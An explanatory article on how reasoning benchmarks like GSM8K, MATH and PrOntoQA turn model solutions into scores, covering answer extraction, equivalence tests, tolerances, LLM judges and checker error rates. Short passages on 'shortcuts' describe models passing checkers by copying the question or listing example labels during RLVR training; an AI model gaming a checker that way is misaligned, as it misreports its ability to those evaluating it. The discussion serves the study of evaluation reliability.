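# Permissive answer checking in reasoning benchmarks: equivalent derivations, lucky answers and shortcuts

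## How a reasoning benchmark turns a written solution into a score

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with stored answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles tasks that take several steps. Two widely used benchmarks are GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, which has problems from American high-school competitions. The model writes a solution to each problem in ordinary text. Because there are thousands of solutions to mark, researchers use a program or a second language model as the checker, and the score is the share of solutions the checker accepts.

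This program or second model is the *checker* (papers also say verifier, grader, scorer or parser). It compares an output with a stored answer or worked solution, called the *reference*. Correct work is often written differently from the reference, since 1/2, 0.5 and "one half" are the same number, so mathematics benchmarks usually rely on a *permissive checker*, which accepts outputs that it treats as equivalent to the reference. A *strict check* also requires a stated form, a format, a set of allowed moves or a pattern of steps. Permissive checkers avoid rejecting correct work just because it differs from the reference, but they also accept some answers that a model reached by luck, bad reasoning or a trick that bypasses the task.

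### From text to verdict

Most prompts instruct the model to show its working before its final answer. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) uses a typical one, which instructs the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box command. LaTeX is the typesetting notation in which models usually write mathematics. The text the model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*. The steps in it that lead from the question to the final answer form the *derivation*. A chain of thought can also contain false starts and repetitions, which are not part of the derivation.

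The checker then does roughly what Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes: it extracts a piece of the text, normalises it, and compares it with the reference under some notion of equivalence. The whole path is

output → final answer → normalised answer → comparison with the reference → accept or reject.

The answer-extraction routine in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last boxed expression or, if there is none, looks for an explicit "the final answer is". It deliberately omits a further fallback to the last number in the text, which on MATH gives credit whenever a digit somewhere in the working happens to equal the reference. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) allows looser fallbacks, including bare numbers and concluding phrases. It counts wrong answers, outputs with no usable answer, and crashed requests separately, but all three count as incorrect in the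 accuracy figure.

The choice of extraction rule can change a score by more than 35 percentage points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once and scored the same responses under three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%. Taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, partly because some responses continued past the marker. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. A loose rule can therefore cause a correct solution to be rejected by passing the wrong string to the comparison. A tight limit on response length can have the same effect. The same model scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

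**Normalisation** removes superficial differences in how answers are written. The checker in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) strips surrounding spaces, LaTeX's mathematics delimiters and text wrappers; *Entropy Regularization* also removes units, degree signs and currency symbols. Ideally, normalisation would convert each answer to a *canonical form*, the one agreed way of writing an answer that has many equivalent forms. This is easy for fractions, where the program divides top and bottom by their greatest common factor. If a program could quickly compute a canonical form for every answer, comparing strings would be enough. This isn't guaranteed in general algebra, so checkers need other comparisons.

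Checkers usually compare an answer with the reference through a cascade of tests. *Entropy Regularization* first compares the normalised strings, then compares the answers as numbers with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and finally subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies, accepting the answer if the difference is zero. This last test stops after five seconds because some expressions take too long to simplify. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of American competition problems, also compares strings and then uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) adds a final stage in which GPT-5.2 re-reads the outputs that the rules could not confirm and judges whether their answers are equivalent to the reference. In each of these cascades, passing one test is enough, so adding a stage at the end can turn rejections into acceptances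 but never the reverse. A checker can therefore become permissive without anyone having decided how permissive it should be.

Some problems have no single final answer that a checker can compare. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, for *Putnam-AXIOM*, and had to modify 221 of them to end in one boxed expression. One original problem asks which positive integers *n* have a certain property. The modified problem asks for the sum of the first *k* such integers, which is 2*k*² − 4*k* + 3. A solver still needs to find the right integers, but the checker accepts the formula even without a proof that they are the right ones.

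The same checkers are now also used in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward costs little and needs no human annotator. *When2Think* (2026) uses the same verdict as both its benchmark measure and its training reward, so a checker's mistakes can affect what the model learns as well as its score.

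### One task, five outputs

Take the task "Write 3/4 + 3/4 as a fraction in lowest terms", with the reference 3/2. Suppose that a model attempts it five times and produces:

- 3/2, from 3/4 + 3/4 = 6/4 = 3/2;
- 6/4, from the same addition without the last step;
- 1.5, from 0.75 + 0.75;
- "3/4 + 3/4", which only copies the question;
- 3/2, from "3+3=6, 4+4=8, so 6/8 = 3/2".

The last derivation contains two errors, and the second happens to undo the first. It adds the denominators to get 6/8, then equates 6/8 with 3/2 instead of 3/4.

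Four checkers grade all five solutions. The first, exact string match, compares the final answer with the characters "3/2". The second, numerical equality, compares the value of the final answer with that of the reference. The third tests numerical equality and also requires every fraction in the answer to be in lowest terms. The fourth is a reader, either a person or a model, who ignores the form of the answer and accepts the solution if its steps are valid and actually work out the sum.

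| Output | Exact string match | Numerical equality | Equality plus lowest-terms test | Reader of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2, sound steps | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 6/4, sound steps | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| 1.5, sound steps | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 3/4 + 3/4, copied | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 3/2, faulty steps | accept | accept | accept | reject |

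In the lowest-terms column, 6/4 fails while the decimal and the copied question pass, which is how such tests behave. STACK, a system for marking students' mathematics online, has a test of this kind. The verdicts recorded in STACK's *LowestTerms* show 2/4 failing and 0.5 passing, because a decimal contains no fraction to reduce. The copied question passes because each 3/4 in it is already in lowest terms. To exclude it, a question setter needs another test that checks whether the answer is a single fraction. The verdicts in STACK's *SingleFrac* show a sum such as *a* + 1/2 failing that test. STACK's *Algebraic Form* warns that the lowest-terms test does not compare the answer with the reference at all, so used alone it would pass 5/7 here.

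Software for marking language models shows the same pattern. The code of cobi-inc's *Math Grader* compares two fractions as strings, with a comment that unreduced fractions should not count as correct, and sends most other pairs to a symbolic comparison. By that logic, it rejects 6/4 when the reference answer is 3/2 but accepts 1.5 and the copied sum.

Other checkers disagree about 6/4. Xin tried 2,062 unreduced fractions on several of them. Math-verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, rejected none of the fractions when set to read LaTeX and all of them when set to read plain expressions. A string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project also rejected all of them. Xin does not count these rejections as defects, because neither of the rejecting checkers claims to handle unreduced fractions. (How often real parsers go wrong on answers that they do claim to handle is a matter for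 the next section.)

### Errors are relative to a target

Whether rejecting 6/4 is an error depends on the benchmark's *target*, the property that its designers want an accepted output to have. A *false accept* is an output that misses the target but passes the checker, and a *false reject* is one that meets the target but fails the checker. Neither term has a meaning until someone names the target, and the fraction task has at least three possible targets.

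If the target is the value, all five outputs meet it, since each final answer is worth 3/2. If the target is the requested form, only the two that end in "3/2" do. If the target is sound reasoning, the outputs that end in 3/2, 6/4 and 1.5 after valid steps meet it, while the copied question and the faulty derivation miss it. Counting the errors in the table above against each target gives:

| Checker | Target: value | Target: requested form | Target: sound reasoning |
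|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 3 false rejects | no errors | 1 false accept, 2 false rejects |
| Numerical equality | no errors | 3 false accepts | 2 false accepts |
| Equality plus lowest-terms test | 1 false reject | 2 false accepts | 2 false accepts, 1 false reject |
| Reader of the steps | 2 false rejects | 2 false accepts, 1 false reject | no errors |

Exact string match is often the crudest checker available, but it makes no errors when the target is form, while the careful reader makes three. A teacher who set this task would probably want both the form and the reasoning, and only the first output has both. No single checker in the table accepts only that output, but the teacher could isolate it by requiring both string match and the careful reader to accept.

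Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors in RLVR, write the same idea in symbols. Let *r*\* be 1 if an output deserves acceptance in the designer's view and 0 if it does not, and let *r̃* be the checker's verdict. Then

- false-accept rate: ρ⁺ = P(*r̃* = 1 | *r*\* = 0)
- false-reject rate: ρ⁻ = P(*r̃* = 0 | *r*\* = 1)

Both rates are conditional on *r*\*, so changing the target can change them even if the outputs and the checker's code stay the same. For exact string match on the five outputs, ρ⁻ is 3/5 when the target is the correct value, 0 when it is the requested form, and 2/3 when it is sound reasoning. Designers usually set *r*\* to the correctness of the final answer. Gupta and Joshi call this "already a choice": if *r*\* should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps becomes a false accept.

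The required form of an answer can be ambiguous in the same way. A student asked to expand (*x* + 1)² might write *x*² + *x* + *x* + 1. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* discusses this kind of response, which is "correct" in that it is equivalent and expanded, but "incorrect" in that the student has not gathered like terms. STACK therefore offers a range of equivalence tests, and the question setter has to choose one. The strictest requires identical expression trees, others allow terms to be reordered and regrouped, and the most permissive accepts any algebraically equivalent expression. A benchmark designer makes the same choice, sometimes only by installing a library and keeping its default settings.

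Checking whether reasoning is sound takes a lot of work. For OpenAI's *PRM800K* dataset, human labellers judged individual steps in model solutions to MATH problems, producing 800,000 labels. Checking a boxed answer requires no such labelling, which largely explains why so many benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning check the final answer instead.

### Four cases to keep apart

The fraction task also contains small versions of four cases that are easy to run together.

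*Valid but non-canonical work* is correct but departs from the reference derivation. A *canonical step* lies on the reference path and follows from one application of a rule that the reference derivation uses. If the reference solves 3/4 + 3/4 by adding the numerators and then reducing, the route 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 = 3/2 is valid but non-canonical. Real problems often have several solutions. In HARP, Yue and colleagues found an average of 2.14 human-written solutions per short-answer problem, and one problem had 14. A measure that follows a single reference can give valid but non-canonical work a lower score. Gulati and colleagues score how well a model predicts each next token of the reference solution, and warn that a model with a different but valid approach may score lower.

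A *lucky answer* is correct even though the derivation does not establish it, for example because it relies on a false step such as 6/8 = 3/2. *Unsupported answer* is a broader term that also covers bare guesses and proofs with gaps. Many papers call all of these false positives, a term that assumes the benchmark is meant to test sound reasoning. A faulty method that gives the right answer to one problem can fail on another. For instance, adding the numerators and the denominators turns 1/2 + 1/3 into 2/5, but the correct sum is 5/6. Even o1-preview, which scored highest of the models Gulati and colleagues tested, at 41.94%, often reached the correct boxed answer through claims it never justified. A human marker would have given those claims little credit.

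A *shortcut* is a repeatable way of passing the checker without doing the task the benchmark is meant to measure. Copying the question is a shortcut because, unlike a pair of errors that cancelled once, it passes a numerical equality check on every task that asks a model to work out an expression. Shortcuts matter most in training, where a model can learn them. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark on which trained models listed the labels of the examples instead of finding the rule behind them.

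*Agreement among samples* uses no reference answer. In *self-consistency*, a researcher samples several derivations and returns the most frequent final answer, but someone still has to decide which answers count as the same. If the five outputs are grouped by exact string, 3/2 wins with two votes, one of them from the faulty derivation. If they are grouped by numerical value, all five agree, including the one that copies the question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses an equivalence checker in this role, comparing a model's candidate answers with its own final answer. An "accept" there means that two answers agree, and both may be wrong.

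## When two final answers count as the same

After extracting a final answer, a checker tests whether it equals the reference. The five common tests, from strictest to most permissive, are an exact string match, a match after normalisation, a symbolic difference that simplifies to zero, numerical closeness, and a language model's judgment. For each test, the table gives an answer that the test accepts and the stricter tests reject.

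| Test | Reference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Normalised string | 1000 | 1,000 |
| Symbolic difference | 4 | √2·√8 |
| Numerical tolerance | 1/3 | 0.333333 |
| Model as judge | *x* ≠ 2 | all real numbers except 2 |

The order is only approximate, because a model can also reject a pair that algebra would prove equal.

### Strings and symbols

A string comparison is fast and predictable, but it accepts only the variations its programmer anticipated. A symbolic test can accept many more. For example, it can match a model's final answer of √2·√8 to a reference answer of 4. Gulati and colleagues use a three-stage symbolic test for their Putnam problems.

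1. The routine normalises both strings. It removes the box, writes LaTeX shorthands out in full, strips units and words such as "dollars", collapses spaces, and deletes the commas in large numbers.
2. SymPy's LaTeX parser turns each string into an algebraic expression. If either string fails to parse, the routine rejects the answer.
3. The routine subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result. Since √2·√8 − 4 simplifies to 0, it accepts the answer.

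The last stage also recognises identities such as sin²θ + cos²θ = 1. If the comparison takes more than five seconds, the routine stops and rejects the answer.

A rejection can therefore mean that the two answers differ, that SymPy failed to simplify their difference to zero, or that it could not parse one of them. All three lower the model's score by the same amount.

### Equality that no program can always decide

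Better software can reduce the number of failed simplifications but can't eliminate them. Danilov and Turuntaev (2016) explain why in *Reliability of Checking an Answer Given by a Mathematical Expression*. They call two expressions syntactically equal if they look the same on the page, and semantically equal if they stand for the same mathematical object. For example, 2ˣ and *e*^(*x* log 2) are the same function written in two ways. Testing whether two expressions are semantically equal means checking whether their difference is zero everywhere, which mathematicians call the constant problem. Richardson proved in 1969 that no algorithm solves this problem for every expression in a class that includes log 2, π, *eˣ*, sin *x* and |*x*|.

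The sine function causes much of the difficulty. Because sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is a whole number, an expression containing sine can encode whether an equation has a whole-number solution. No algorithm can determine that for every equation, so no algorithm can determine, for every such expression, whether it is zero.

Most benchmark answers are much simpler than this. For example, a program can always compare two polynomials by expanding them and matching coefficients. In practice, a checker more often fails because its algebra system lacks a rule. One system that Danilov and Turuntaev tried could not tell whether 2ˣ equals *e*^(*x* log 2), and its developers fixed this in a later version. Richardson's theorem implies that some gaps of this kind will always remain, though not necessarily in school or competition mathematics.

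When an algebra system returns neither "true" nor "false", the checker must still accept or reject the answer. Gulati and colleagues chose to reject it. Danilov and Turuntaev, who were building teaching software, thought rejection was the worse default because it penalizes students for the program's limitations. They preferred to run another test. The program evaluates *f*, the reference minus the student's answer, at up to *m* different random points in an interval. It rejects the answer as soon as it finds a nonzero value and accepts it if every value is zero.

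In exact arithmetic, this test never rejects a correct answer. It accepts a wrong one only if all *m* points happen to be zeros of *f*. That is impossible if *f* has fewer than *m* zeros in the interval. Otherwise, if the computer can represent *M* numbers in the interval and *f* is zero at *k* of them, the probability of a mistake is

P(error) = *k*/*M* × (*k* − 1)/(*M* − 1) × … × (*k* − *m* + 1)/(*M* − *m* + 1).

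With a million representable numbers, 100 zeros and five test points, the chance that every test point lands on a zero is about 10⁻²⁰. It can be higher for functions that oscillate rapidly, since they can have many more zeros. The interval matters too. Between 1 and 2, |*x*| and *x* are equal everywhere, so no number of test points there could distinguish them.

Symbolic simplification thus tends to err by missing true equalities, and random testing by accepting false ones. Computers also round most decimals, so in a random test 2ˣ and *e*^(*x* log 2) can differ in the last digit even though the functions are equal. The test therefore needs to treat very small differences as zero.

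### How close is close enough

A tolerance says how large a difference the checker should ignore. One of the four checkers in Xin's audit is a cascade that compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions. Its numerical stage uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, which means that it accepts an answer *a* for a reference *b* when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |*b*|.

The cascade permits a larger error when the reference answer is larger. The limit is 0.01 for a reference of 100 and 1 for a reference of 10,000, so the cascade accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that were wrong by exactly one. It rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287.

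The average false-accept rate of 16.0% is not very informative here, because it depends entirely on how many references are large. This fault would never appear on a benchmark whose answers are all below 10,000, but on one with large counting problems, the checker would accept off-by-one errors, which are common there and the most important to reject. An absolute tolerance, which permits the same error for every reference, avoids this but is too loose for very small numbers. For example, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts an answer of 0 when the reference is 10⁻⁷. It would be safer to apply a tolerance only when the reference is not a whole number.

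Someone still has to decide whether a rounded answer is correct. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists the old checker's rejection of 0.333333 for 1/3 as a fault, and the new checker accepts the decimal. Six correct digits are enough for a measurement, but rejecting the decimal was correct for competition problems that require an exact value.

### A model as judge

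These tests all handle answers in words poorly. A language model can do better if it is given the question, the reference answer and the answer being marked, and asked whether the two answers agree. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models in this way to measure how often a rule-based checker rejects correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Prime Verifier, a checker common in RLVR, marked the responses. Two different language models then checked the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier had rejected.

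Both models judged 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, to be correct. To test these verdicts, Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and disagreed with one. This is good evidence that the false rejects they found are real. They did not report a similar check of the answers that only one model or neither model judged correct, so there may be more false rejects among those.

The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. It also differs from the false-reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If a model gives 900 correct answers out of 1,000 and the checker rejects 5% of those along with all 100 wrong ones, 45 of the 145 rejections, or 31%, are mistaken. A better model would raise that percentage even if the checker stayed the same, because there would be fewer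 wrong answers to reject. Xu and colleagues collected about a million responses, so the 87,000 false rejects are less than 9% of the total.

The most common cause was ordinary words in the reference or the answer. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces, came second, and notation differences, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other, came third. One of the two judging models also sorted the cases by cause, so the ranking is less certain than the count.

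TinyV is a small language model that Xu and colleagues trained to recheck answers that Prime Verifier has rejected. They built it for RLVR, where their training algorithm learns nothing from a problem if all the sampled solutions get the same reward. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct solution for about 50% of the problems, whereas the language models found none for only 35%. The model could have learned from the problems that make up the difference, but did not. Adding TinyV raised pass rates by up to 10% on a set of problems whose answers are hard to check. However, since TinyV checks only rejected answers, it can correct false rejects but not false accepts.

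### Equal value, wrong form

All of these tests check in some way whether two answers have the same value. For many tasks, that is too weak, as with the copied sum 3/4 + 3/4, which passed the numerical test. The problem gets worse as the checker gets better at algebra. If the task is to evaluate √2·√8, a model can return "√2·√8", and Gulati and colleagues' routine will accept it because SymPy does the evaluation the model was supposed to do and gets 4.

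The same ambiguity affects the evidence that researchers use to compare checkers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) lists correct answers that a string comparison missed and Math-Verify recovered. In one example, the reference is (*x* − 1)² and the model's answer is *x*² − 2*x* + 1. The two strings alone don't show whether a checker should accept this answer. If the task is to find a polynomial with certain properties, accepting it corrects the string comparison's mistake, but if the task is to factorise *x*² − 2*x* + 1, the model has only repeated the question.

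OpenAI's grader for PRM800K handles some of these cases by restricting what SymPy may compare. OpenAI describes its logic as conservative and says that it sometimes rejects correct answers and might sometimes admit wrong ones. The copy of the code in cobi-inc's *Math Grader* shows how this works. The grader accepts an answer immediately if its normalised string matches the reference. If the strings differ, it applies the following rules:

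- If both answers are fractions, reject. This is why 6/4 fails against 3/2.
- If one answer is a whole number and the other is not, reject.
- Otherwise, ask SymPy whether the difference is zero, but only if the two expressions contain at most two different letters between them and avoid certain patterns that can make SymPy hang or fail.

The fraction rule is meant to reject unreduced answers, but it checks only whether the fraction matches the reference, so it works only when every reference fraction is already reduced. If a benchmark stored 2/4 as its reference, the grader would accept 2/4 and reject 1/2.

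The rule about whole numbers rejects √2·√8 when the reference is 4, and it has the useful side effect of rejecting a copied question on any numerical task with a whole-number answer. A copied question can still pass if the answer is a fraction, because 3/4 + 3/4 is not a single fraction and goes to SymPy. The limit on letters makes the grader reject some answers that are correct in both value and form, only because it does not run the comparison. It rejects *c* + *b* + *a* for *a* + *b* + *c* because there are three letters, and 1 + sin *x* for sin *x* + 1 because the code also counts the letters in "sin".

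Software for teaching mathematics usually treats value and form as separate conditions. The help page *isSimplified marking method for maths cloze* describes a system in which the question setter combines a test of symbolic equivalence with a test of simplification. If the answer is 3*x*, then 5*x* − 2*x* passes the first test but fails the second. Both tests accept 3*x*² + 2*x* and 2*x* + 3*x*², so students can order the terms as they like. OpenAI's fraction rule also rejects the unreduced fraction 6/4, but it does so by skipping the test of value, so the grader cannot distinguish an unreduced answer from a wrong one.

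Checking the two conditions separately also makes partial credit possible. *Require simplified answers in a fraction addition question*, a tutorial from the quiz software company Wiris, shows how to make a question accept 3/2 and reject 6/4, with an optional second rule that gives 6/4 half marks. Benchmarks almost always give full credit or none, so they must either accept 6/4 despite its unsimplified form or mark it wrong.

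The software must also check the form before it evaluates the answer. Wiris' *Keep arguments unevaluated* explains that its quizzes simplify students' answers by default. To set a task such as "write a fraction equivalent to 2/3 but not equal to it in form", the setter has to switch simplification off, because otherwise 4/6 turns into 2/3 before marking begins. SymPy also reduces 6/4 to 3/2 as soon as it reads it, so a benchmark that tests for lowest terms has to inspect the original string.

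### Where the errors come from

Checkers can make errors when extracting an answer, when comparing it with the reference, or by enforcing a form that the task didn't require. Published audits often combine these errors into a single number, but several give enough detail to separate them.

Extracting the final answer caused the largest differences. In February 2025, Hugging Face used Math-Verify to re-mark all 3,751 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested them on 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. The old checker looked for a fixed closing sentence, shown in the prompt's five worked examples. It missed correct answers that followed other wording or appeared only in a box. With the new checker, the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put their answers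 in boxes. Some of the overall gain came from better comparison of answers, particularly sets and matrices.

Hugging Face did not report how many wrong answers the new checker accepts, and a rise in scores alone can't show that a checker is more accurate. But there is other evidence that the old scores were too low. The Qwen models had scored well below the figures their developers reported, and their scores more than doubled after the change.

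*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separates extraction from comparison more directly by applying three scorers to the same responses. Two Qwen3 models answered MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, eight times each. Although prompted to finish with a line starting "Answer:", they often put the answer in a box instead.

| Scorer | Extraction | Comparison | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
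| A | "Answer:" line only | normalised strings | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | "Answer:" line, otherwise a box | normalised strings | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C | Math-Verify's own rules | symbolic | 96.35% | 94.53% |

Looking for a boxed answer added 59.6 points to the smaller model's score and 36.7 to the larger one's. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2 and 22.8 points. The post attributes these gains to symbolic comparison, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of symbolic comparison.

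The post's other results suggest that comparison explains most of it. The same models also answered problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Whole numbers seldom need a symbolic test, and the gain from B to C was only 1.3 to 3.3 points. If Math-Verify's gains on MATH-500 came mainly from finding more boxes, the gain on the AIME should have been larger too.

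A change in how a model writes its answers can reverse the result of an experiment. In the post's experiment, training the 8B model to reason more briefly also made its answers plainer. Its accuracy rose from 78.15% to 85.70% under scorer B but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under scorer C. Much of that fall was an extraction error, because the trained model often wrote only an "Answer:" line and Math-Verify could not read some of those lines. A second pass that looked for them recovered 3.23 points.

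To examine comparison errors, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, instead of using model responses. Some rewrites preserve the answer's meaning by construction, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction as a decimal. If the checker is supposed to compare values, every rejection of such a rewrite is a false reject, and nobody has to judge whether the answer is right. Other rewrites, such as adding 1 to the answer, change the meaning and test for false accepts. With 43 types of rewrite and four checkers, this gave 307,420 verdicts.

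| Checker | Accepted, of the equivalent rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade with SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The first column gives the figures Xin reports, which leave out rewrites that a checker doesn't claim to support, so the inputs differed slightly between the four checkers. The second column adds those rewrites back at the rejection rates Xin gives for them. With them included, the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade, and the gap between the best and worst checkers grows from about 41 points to about 45.

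Few of the failures involved difficult mathematics. White space and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures when it was reading LaTeX, and a single full stop after 1/2 could cause one. The cascade was right whenever it returned a verdict on these rewrites, but it crashed on 12.7% of them. Xin found that Math-Verify also failed on some harder forms. It rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, although Hugging Face had announced that Math-Verify completely fixed the old checker's problems with sets, among other things.

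Xin ranks string comparison above Math-Verify, whereas *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* finds Math-Verify ahead by about 20 points. The results are compatible because the two papers test different mixtures of answers. About half of Xin's rewrites change only white space or punctuation, which the string normaliser handles well. The Qwen models more often wrote an answer in a different mathematical form, such as 2√2 for √8, which Math-Verify handles well. Xin's figures are useful for finding faults, but they can't be used to predict how many points a model would lose on a benchmark, because models don't produce each variation equally often.

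Some rejections are not extraction or comparison errors. The cascade crashed on all 2,062 of Xin's unreduced fractions, which is a fault. The string normaliser rejected the same fractions, but this is a fault only if the task did not ask for lowest terms, because it then penalises models for breaking a rule they were never given.

Benchmarks don't always match their checks to their instructions. Gulati and colleagues tell models to simplify their answers as much as possible, but their symbolic test accepts unsimplified ones. Scorer A, by contrast, enforced the requested "Answer:" line so strictly that a model with over 96% of its answers correct under scorer C scored less than 19%. The lower score may be a fair measure of whether the model followed the formatting instruction, but most readers of a mathematics benchmark would take it as a measure of mathematical ability.

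## Canonical and non-canonical steps in a derivation

A program that checks a derivation rather than its final answer has to work out what each sentence claims, test whether the claim follows, and decide which kinds of step to allow. This is difficult with ordinary mathematical prose. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) made it feasible by introducing PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need only one rule of logic.

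### How PrOntoQA builds a question and reads the answer

A program generates each question in four stages.

1. It creates an *ontology*, a hierarchy of 3 to 10 concepts such as cat, carnivore and mammal. Each concept is a subtype of the next, and some have a property, such as not being herbivorous. The hierarchy never branches.
2. It picks a starting concept at random, assigns a named individual to it ("Fae is a cat") and walks up the hierarchy. Each move, or *hop*, uses *modus ponens*: from "all A are B" and "*x* is an A", conclude "*x* is a B". The walk ends after a set number of hops, at a concept or a property.
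3. It translates the ontology into English sentences, which form the context of the question. Half the time it asks about the conclusion of the walk, so that the correct label is "True", and half the time about its negation, so that the label is "False".
4. It translates the walk into a reference derivation, one sentence per step.

Each question has a unique proof. In the paper's main example, the context includes the facts that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are mammals, and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The question is whether Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The reference derivation has five lines:

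1. Fae is a cat. (given)
2. Cats are carnivores. (given)
3. Fae is a carnivore. (from lines 1 and 2)
4. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. (given)
5. Fae is not herbivorous. (from lines 3 and 4)

The prompt contains eight solved questions in this style, followed by a new one for the model to answer. Because the sentences come from a small grammar, a parser can translate the model's answer into logic. "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "Cats are carnivores" becomes ∀*x*(cat(*x*) → carnivore(*x*)). The checker then searches for a proof of each sentence. If it cannot parse a sentence, it marks that sentence incorrect.

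### Validity, atomicity and utility

Saparov and He classify every step by three properties.

*Validity* is whether the step follows from what came before. A step is strictly valid if modus ponens alone can prove it, and broadly valid if the proof needs a further rule. The only further rule that came up in practice combines two general statements, for example to conclude "cats are mammals" from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". Modus ponens can't do this, because it only yields conclusions about an individual such as Fae. Any other step is invalid, such as "Every carnivore is a cat" when the context says only that every cat is a carnivore.

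*Atomicity* is whether the step takes exactly one rule application. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is strictly valid but non-atomic, because it skips "Fae is a carnivore". Restating a given fact also counts as a rule application, so leaving out line 2 makes line 3 non-atomic.

*Utility* is whether the step helps reach the goal. A step is misleading if its premises are in the reference proof but its conclusion is not. For example, after line 3, a model could conclude from the context that Fae is a mammal. That is true and properly derived, but it doesn't help show that Fae is not herbivorous.

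In these terms, a canonical step is strictly valid, atomic and not misleading, as all five lines of the reference derivation are.

### Four ways to score the same proof

Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of allowed steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Their four metrics differ in which steps the path may contain:

- *strict proof accuracy* allows only canonical steps;
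- *"skip" proof accuracy* also allows strictly valid steps that jump over others;
- *broad proof accuracy* allows canonical and broadly valid steps, but not strictly valid jumps;
- *valid proof accuracy* allows all of these.

The table scores five derivations of the Fae conclusion by the route each describes. The last is an invented case whose argument depends on false claims.

| Derivation | Strict | "Skip" | Broad | Valid |
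|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, lines 1 to 5 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Line 2 left out | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Line 1, then "Every cat is not herbivorous", then line 5 | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| Reference, with "Every carnivore is a cat" added after line 3 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Line 1, then "Cats are fish", "Fae is a fish", "Fish are not herbivorous", then line 5 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

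The fourth derivation contains an invalid step but still passes every metric, including the strict one. The false sentence is off the path, since lines 1 to 5 reach the conclusion without it. A human marker would probably deduct something. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematical proofs, has experts record such defects separately. They note the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole proof, and any recoverable errors, which do not necessarily invalidate it. A proof counts as fully correct only if it has neither kind of error.

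The pseudocode in Saparov and He's appendix is more lenient than the table. For each sentence, it searches for a proof from the context and the earlier sentences it has accepted, and that proof can be of any length unless a stricter metric limits it. "Fae is not herbivorous" always has such a proof, whatever the model wrote before it. The pseudocode therefore accepts the fish derivation under "skip" and valid accuracy, and the third derivation under "skip" accuracy. It would also accept an answer consisting only of "Fae is not herbivorous". The checker would then be supplying the proof itself, much as SymPy evaluates √2·√8 for a model that only copied it.

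### What the 2022 experiments found

In September 2022, Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each on six OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. They varied the model, the number of hops (one, three or five), the order of the context sentences and the kind of ontology. Fictional ontologies used invented words such as "wumpus", false ones used real words in wrong relations, and true ones agreed with the real world. The scores are now out of date, but the pattern of errors influenced later work.

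Only the most capable model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance, and its individual steps were mostly sound. For five-hop questions about fictional concepts, the paper reports that 93.2% of steps were strictly valid, 2.4% broadly valid and 5.9% invalid. These add up to 101.5%, so at least one figure is wrong. The paper also reports that 93.2% of steps were canonical and 2.4% were non-atomic. Since every broadly valid step is non-atomic, that would leave no non-atomic steps that were strictly valid. The figures support little more than the claim that roughly nine steps in ten were strictly valid.

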